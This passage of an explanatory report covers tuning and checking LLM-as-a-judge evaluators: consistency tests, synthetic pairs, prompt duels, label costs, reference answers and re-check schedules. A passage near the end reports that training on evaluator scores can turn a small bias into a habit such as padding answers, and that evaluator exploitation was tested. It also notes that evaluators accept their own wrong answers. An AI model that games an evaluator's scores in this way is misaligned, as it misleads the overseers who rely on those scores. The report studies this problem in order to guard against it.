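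The criteria cost little to add, but they can lower accuracy. The maths sentence that helped GPT-5.4 lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in maths from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score, and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. There were only 183 maths questions, but the second drop is too large to be chance. A team without labels could easily have added the sentence to Sonnet's prompt and assumed it helped.

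The team also has to know which criterion applies to each question. RewardBench 2 sorts its questions into categories, but a company would have to sort its own users' questions, and the evaluator would get the wrong instruction for any question sorted incorrectly.

### Choosing the most consistent evaluator

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a test for comparing evaluators without labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the evaluator judges every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 19,500 verdicts. SAGE then measures two kinds of inconsistency:

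- **Order:** the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- **Logic:** the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

The researchers estimate that a full run costs less than $7 with a cheap model, while the same number of human judgments would cost about $82,000.

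Across thirteen models, those that SAGE found less consistent also tended to make more errors on labelled benchmarks. The rank correlation between order inconsistency and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. Logical inconsistency correlated with error rate about as strongly.

These correlations are high, but the thirteen models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most reasonable tests would put such different models in roughly the right order. Choosing between similar models is harder. The small Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both the easy and the hard answers, but it is probably not the better judge in general. SAGE also seems unsuited to choosing prompts, since changing the prompt had little effect on Qwen3-4B's results.

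Feng and colleagues found that having the evaluator write criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers reduced order inconsistency by 16.1% and logical inconsistency by 11.0%. Without fixed criteria, an evaluator might reward detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. Panels of several models also helped a little, but having copies of one model debate the answers usually made the verdicts less consistent.

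But an evaluator can apply a bad criterion consistently, as the longer-answer rule does. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3%, yet Qwen's scores were closer to people's.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) asked two leading families of models financial questions in many variations. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and most of these were identical in every variation. Evaluators probably have the same problem, although they compare answers rather than answer questions. Frequent contradictions are a good reason to reject an evaluator, but their absence is only weak evidence in its favour.

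### Synthetic comparisons

A team can also create pairs of answers in which it already knows the better one, such as a correct reply and a copy that states the wrong fee. It can then use these pairs instead of human-labeled ones to choose or rewrite the evaluator's prompt.

*Self-Taught Evaluators*, a 2024 method from Meta, uses such pairs to train the base model's weights. A language model first answers an instruction, then writes a similar but different instruction and answers that one. The second answer may be well written but should answer the original instruction less well. The evaluator judges the pair several times with written reasoning, and the method trains it on the attempts that reached the expected verdict. The process then repeats with the improved evaluator. This raised Llama 3 70B's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*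 (2025) has the same goal for evaluators that judge answers about images.

The main difficulty is making the pairs realistic. Lukassen and colleagues used a set in which GPT-4 Turbo had written a clear and a less clear answer to each of 533 maths and science questions. LLMs from 2026 picked the clear answer 94% to 98% of the time. On comparisons from public preference datasets, the same models scored 72% to 80%. Noisy labels explain some of that gap, but a team can't learn much about which prompt is best if every prompt scores 97%.

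A high score can also fall when something else about the answers changes. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the clear answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Still, a team should include several kinds of fault in its synthetic pairs and vary the style of both answers. Otherwise it may tune the evaluator to spot one artificial mistake.

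### Tuning task prompts with an evaluator

The Prompt Duel Optimizer has a different purpose. It leaves the evaluator alone and uses it to improve a *task prompt*, the instructions for a model that answers questions. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, describe these steps:

1. Start with 20 to 50 candidate task prompts.
2. Choose two prompts and run both on the same questions.
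3. Have the evaluator pick the better output for each question, and record the wins.
4. Choose the next pair, favouring prompts that could still be the best and opponents they haven't clearly beaten.
5. From time to time, rewrite the leading prompt and add the new version to the pool.
6. At the end, keep the prompt that beats the most others.

The fourth step uses *Double Thompson Sampling*, which draws random win rates consistent with the results so far. Prompts with few results get more chances to be compared because their draws vary more, while the optimizer makes few comparisons with prompts that have clearly lost.

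With Llama 3.3 70B as the evaluator, the winning prompts had the highest accuracy of any label-free method on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. The results depended on how well the evaluator could judge each task. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct one 89% of the time on a task about tracking objects, but only 59% of the time on one about geometric shapes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was correct 87% of the time on the shapes task, and using it as the evaluator led to better prompts.

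Wu and colleagues also ran a small human check on 20 answers to search questions for which Llama had scored the optimizer's output and a rival method's output differently. Ten graduate students compared the outputs without knowing their source, and on average 87% of them preferred the one with the higher score. This is encouraging, but 20 examples are few, and the check left out every case where Llama's scores were equal. It also tested the evaluator that gave the final scores using a reference answer, not the one that decided the duels without one.

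A team can't easily use this method to tune an evaluator's own prompt. The team would need a second evaluator to pick the better of two verdicts, and the first would then learn to copy the second, including its mistakes.

### Human labels in the background

The evidence that these methods work still comes from human labels or answers that people have checked. Zhou and colleagues compared scores with human ratings, as did Xu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues used LLMBar and RewardBench 2, while Lail and Markham used RewardBench 2 alone. Wu and colleagues used answer keys and human-written reference answers. Many of the base models also learned from human preferences during training, so an evaluator built on one partly depends on human labels even if its prompt uses none.

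This matters most to a team whose comparisons are unlike those in the benchmarks. Without labels, it can discard configurations that heavily favour one position or often give contradictory verdicts. To find out whether a new criterion helps or hurts on the team's own questions, as with Sonnet and maths, it needs at least a small held-out set with labels it can trust.

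## Deciding whether to buy labels, and when to buy them again

Before paying for labels, a team would like to know how much they add beyond label-free methods. The best evidence would be a test that tunes the same evaluator prompt with and without labels and measures both results on the same comparisons, but no one seems to have published one. Zhou and colleagues compared ZEPO only with other label-free methods, Wu and colleagues reported results for their prompt duels mainly against label-free methods, and Salinas and colleagues didn't include a label-free search.

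### The closest comparisons

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came close, but they mostly trained the base model's weights instead of tuning a prompt. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the base model labels its own training data:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the examples labelled so far.
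3. Fix any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".
4. Keep the change if it improves the score below, and occasionally even if it doesn't. Then return to step 2.
5. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

**score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions**

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as correct maths.

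The researchers trained Llama 3 70B to compare chatbot answers, once with ICM's labels and once with crowd workers' labels. Training on ICM's labels gave clearly higher accuracy on a test set labelled by majority vote. Each crowd label used for training was one worker's vote, so cleaner crowd labels might have narrowed the gap.

In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, about the same as with the correct labels. Human annotators scored only 60%, so their labels were unreliable.

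ICM failed when the researchers invented a preference that no model could guess. In each pair of poems, they always preferred the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it matched their choices no more often than chance. Human labels are most valuable for preferences like this, and a company's house style may well include some.

Lail and Markham ran a smaller comparison on RewardBench 2. Besides the one-sentence criteria, they tried showing GPT-5.4 a wrong answer to another question, along with the score it had given that answer. Unlike writing a criterion, picking a wrong answer requires a label.

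| Added to the prompt | One score per answer | Eight scores, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A wrong answer with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| A one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The free criterion did better, but a single randomly chosen example is a very weak form of labelled tuning.

### Why gains from different papers can't be subtracted

A 10-point gain without labels in one paper and a 15-point gain with them in another don't show that labels add five points, because the papers probably started from different prompts, and a bad prompt is easy to improve. Evidently AI's *How to align LLM judge with human labels* (2025), a software vendor's tutorial, raises agreement from 67% to 96% with 50 labelled code reviews. But its first prompt had only two sentences, and the tutorial measured the gain on the same reviews whose expert comments had guided the prompt's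 revision.

The gains may also overlap, as ZEPO's did with those from averaging both answer orders, and labelled tuning may fix some of the same errors. A gain of 0.10 in correlation can't be converted into points of agreement without the original data.

### A procedure for deciding

A team can settle the question for its own evaluator in stages, and stop as soon as the next stage isn't worth the money:

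1. Choose a strong base model, average both answer orders and write a short criterion for each type of question.
2. Have people label 200 random comparisons from real use, and have a second person label 100 of them.
3. Compare the evaluator's agreement with people to their agreement with one another.
4. Read the disagreements and look for a pattern.
5. Buy tuning labels only if the shortfall is large and the pattern is clear.

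Suppose the evaluator agrees with people on 70% of comparisons and two people agree on 82%. The human ceiling is between 82% and 90%, depending on how much the comparisons vary in difficulty, so the evaluator is at least 12 points short. If the gap were less than about ten points, it could be due to chance with this many labels, and the team should usually stop.

The 200 comparisons contain 60 disagreements. If the evaluator picked the longer answer in 42 of them, the team has probably found a bias, since chance would rarely produce more than 38. It can try adding a rule about length and buy new labels only to test that rule. If the disagreements have no pattern, more tuning labels are unlikely to help, and a stronger base model or statistical correction is a better choice.

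### When three points are worth $1,140

Suppose a bank compares two versions of its chatbot 50 times a year, using 500 questions each time. People prefer the better version in 53% of comparisons. If the evaluator's errors favour neither version, it will pick the better version in this share of comparisons:

**50% + (2 × agreement − 1) × 3 points**

An evaluator with 70% agreement is expected to prefer the better version in 51.2% of comparisons, and one with 73% agreement in 51.4%. Both figures are within one standard error (2.2 points) of an even split, so the bank chooses the wrong version 30% of the time with the 70% evaluator and 27% of the time with the 73% evaluator. The three-point gain in agreement prevents between one and two wrong choices a year.

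The bank could get the same benefit by judging about 660 questions instead of 500. At $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts, judging the extra questions in both orders costs $1.34 per decision, or $67 a year, compared with $1,140 for 1,000 tuning labels at $1.14 each.

More questions don't help if the evaluator's errors favour the worse version enough to change the result. Suppose people prefer the old version in 53 of every 100 comparisons, but the new one is wordier, and the evaluator makes 17 errors in favour of the new version and 13 in favour of the old. It picks the new version 47 + 17 − 13 = 51 times, so the bank will usually release the worse chatbot. If tuning removes three of the 17 errors, the evaluator picks the new version 48 times.

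| Evaluator's errors | Wrong choices at 70% agreement | Wrong choices at 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Favour neither version | 30% | 27% |
| Favour the worse version | 67% | 19% |

If five of the bank's 50 decisions are like this, tuning prevents about 2.4 wrong choices a year. The tuning labels pay for themselves in a year if each wrong choice costs at least the amount in the last row:

| | Crowd workers | Specialists |
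|---|---|---|
| 200 measuring labels | $228 | $4,334 |
| 100 second labels | $114 | $2,167 |
| 1,000 tuning labels | $1,140 | $21,670 |
| Break-even cost of a wrong choice | $475 | $9,000 |

The last row leaves out the measuring labels because the bank has already paid for them by the time it makes this decision. It also leaves out the cost of staff time, which could easily exceed the crowd workers' pay.

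This is a favourable case because every error that tuning removed had favoured the worse version. If tuning has an even chance of working, the break-even cost doubles. It doubles again if the bank has to replace the prompt after six months. The bank also couldn't confirm a three-point gain with 200 labels, though it could see whether the evaluator still favours long answers.

### How the answer changes with use

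The measuring labels are usually enough for comparing drafts during development, because a wrong choice does little harm and a later test may correct it. The team should spend any extra money on more comparisons.

For an important release, having people compare the two versions directly is often better than relying on the evaluator. At the crowd-worker price, 500 labels cost $570 and would identify the better version in the bank's example 91% of the time. The evaluator would do so about 70% of the time, even when its errors favour neither version. Labels for four such releases a year would cost $2,280.

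Public leaderboards need labels for every model they rank, because an evaluator can be biased towards some models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Labels* that a model used as an evaluator tends to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Tuning the evaluator's prompt may not remove this bias, so the labels are more useful for correcting each model's score.

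In specialist fields, a team should still buy labels to measure its evaluator, even at specialist prices. Krumdick and colleagues cite a study of just 25 questions in which GPT-4 agreed only moderately with professionals in dietetics and mental health. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the automatic grades differed substantially from the human examiners'.

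Experts' time may be better spent on writing criteria than on labelling. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a structured scoring guide raised the evaluator's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63, but the baseline was weak, because someone without financial expertise had written its prompt. In *ICBCBench* (2026), evaluators given experts' criteria for financial reports agreed with experts on 72.9% of comparisons, more often than the experts agreed with one another. But that test used only 36 samples, chosen because experts agreed strongly on them.

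Legal research shows similar results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, lists an evaluator that used attorneys' yes-or-no criteria and agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73. Pairs of attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64, although a majority is easier to match than an individual.

Training a chatbot on an evaluator's scores is the riskiest way to use the evaluator. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, so a small bias in the evaluator can grow into a habit in the chatbot, such as padding every answer. The original tuning set won't reveal this, because its answers come from before the training. The team needs to collect new labels on the latest answers at regular intervals, and should stop training if scores keep rising but people don't prefer the newer answers.

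Some evidence suggests that label-free rewards can work. Wen and colleagues trained one assistant with a reward model based on 5,000 ICM labels, and another with a reward model based on production-quality human labels. The two did about equally well on average, though the label-free one was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. But another reward model scored them, so the test doesn't show which assistant people would prefer. According to Lambert, leading AI labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

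Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran a small test for evaluator exploitation. Revising research proposals for a particular evaluator over six rounds produced no moderate or large gain beyond what general revision produced. This is only mildly reassuring, because training involves far more attempts.

### Buying reference answers instead

If factual errors are the main problem, the team can pay experts to write correct answers and put these in the evaluator's prompt. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 160 business and finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong, and the evaluators then had to pick the right answer from a pair. The table shows the evaluators' agreement with the experts (kappa), split by whether the evaluator's model could answer the question itself.

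| Base model | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The expert's answer helped most where the evaluator would otherwise have been wrong. With that answer as a reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B matched or beat GPT-4o without one. These gains are much larger than prompt tuning usually brings, but the test measured only correctness, and every pair contained one right and one wrong answer.

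Experts don't have to write every reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with an expert's answer. It fell to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference, so checking matters. The researchers found errors in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with their MT-Bench questions.

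Each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour to write, clean and check. At $100 an hour plus 30% overhead, that hour costs $130. The $21,670 for 1,000 specialist labels would buy about 167 reference answers, or about 670 if a specialist could check a model's draft in 15 minutes.

A reference answer also lasts longer than a label. A label applies only to two particular answers, while a reference can help judge every future chatbot's answer to the same question until the facts change, such as when a bank changes a fee and has to update its references. References are little use for judging tone, or for live conversations with questions nobody has seen before. A bank could buy references for its 150 most important factual questions and use ordinary labels to check the rest.

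### When the base model changes

Model providers retire old versions, so a team will eventually have to move its evaluator to a new base model. Zhang and Yang tested what happens if the prompt stays the same. They had old and new versions of three open models score up to 300 research proposals, then compared the top 30% under each version.

| Old and new version | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Increase over rerunning the same version |
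|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | unclear | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Some of the changes were random, since a model doesn't always give the same proposal the same score. A worse problem was that the new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this. On code reviews, the same model's scores still distinguished good work from bad.

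These evaluators scored single texts with prompts that nobody had tuned on human labels. A tuned prompt can also work badly with a different model. In the Evidently AI tutorial, the final prompt scored 98% with GPT-4o mini, 96% with a Claude model and 72% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) replaces or supplements written instructions with learned numerical inputs. How much these inputs helped depended on the base model and the task, and the study leaves transfer between base models to future work.

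Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before switching, with these questions in order:

1. Does the new version give more than half of the answers the same score, or barely separate good answers from bad? If so, don't use it.
2. Does the ranking change more than it does when either version repeats its own scoring? If so, rescore the old answers or keep the old version.
3. Do more than 10% of answers cross the pass mark? If so, calibrate the new scores.

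In a test of the rules on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the new model was stricter and 12.5% of the test proposals crossed the pass mark, so the rules required calibration. On a larger set, 33% crossed it, and calibration reduced this to 19%.

For an evaluator that compares answers, the team can do a simpler check by running both versions on its old labelled comparisons and seeing which agrees with people more often. Running 200 comparisons in both orders costs less than $2 per version. The old labels are still valid because the answers haven't changed, so the team doesn't have to buy them again, though it may have to rewrite the prompt.

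### When the answers change

New labels become necessary when the chatbot or its users change. The best evidence comes from runs in which Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of conversations. After more tuning, all twelve set-ups did better than the original prompt, though most didn't fully regain their earlier advantage. Labelled examples were the steadiest method with Gemma 4, with an error 39.7% below the original prompt's before the change and 39.5% below it just afterwards.

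The researchers also compared a fixed tuning schedule with one that retuned the prompt when errors rose. The table shows the average error on a five-point scale with GPT-5.4 nano.

| When the prompt is retuned | New rubrics | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Error of at least 0.4 over the last 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Error of at least 0.6 over the last 50 labels | 0.56 | 0.54 |

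Reacting quickly worked best, but the experiment supplied a human score for every conversation immediately and at no cost. A team that pays for labels can't monitor its evaluator this closely. The experiment also varied the mix of conversations but not the chatbot, so it is less clear what happens when a much better model writes the answers.

The evaluator's agreement with human labels will probably fall as the answers improve, even if the evaluator is as good as before, because people also find it harder to choose between two strong answers. The team should have two people label some of the new comparisons and check how often they agree before concluding that the evaluator has gotten worse.

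Running the evaluator regularly on a fixed set of old answers also helps. If its verdicts on these change by more than the usual randomness, the evaluator has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model without notice. If only the results on new answers change, a change in the chatbot or its users is the more likely cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to separate these two causes, using evaluators altered by switching to a smaller model or a stricter prompt.

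### A schedule for re-checking

A team can buy a small random sample each month and save larger purchases for when something changes:

| When | What to do | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Label random comparisons from current use, and rerun the fixed set | 50 |
| Every quarter | Combine three months of labels and compare agreement with the original figure | none |
| Before changing the base model | Run both versions on the old labelled comparisons | none |
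| After a major change to the chatbot or its users | Label comparisons of the new answers, with a second label for half | 150 to 300 |
| If quarterly agreement has clearly fallen | Repeat the original measurement, then decide whether to retune | 300 |

Fifty labels can reveal only a very large drop in agreement, so 150 are more useful. If agreement was originally 70%, 95 or fewer matches in a quarterly check of 150 labels is a good reason to investigate. A result that low would occur by chance in about one check in twenty if agreement were still 70%, but in about four in five if it had fallen to 60%.

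The monthly labels add up to 600 a year, which cost about $680 from crowd workers or $13,000 from specialists. A team that can't afford the specialist price could label 50 comparisons every quarter and rely more on the fixed set. Teams should test the current evaluator on each batch and only then add the batch to the tuning set, so that the next round of tuning uses recent answers.
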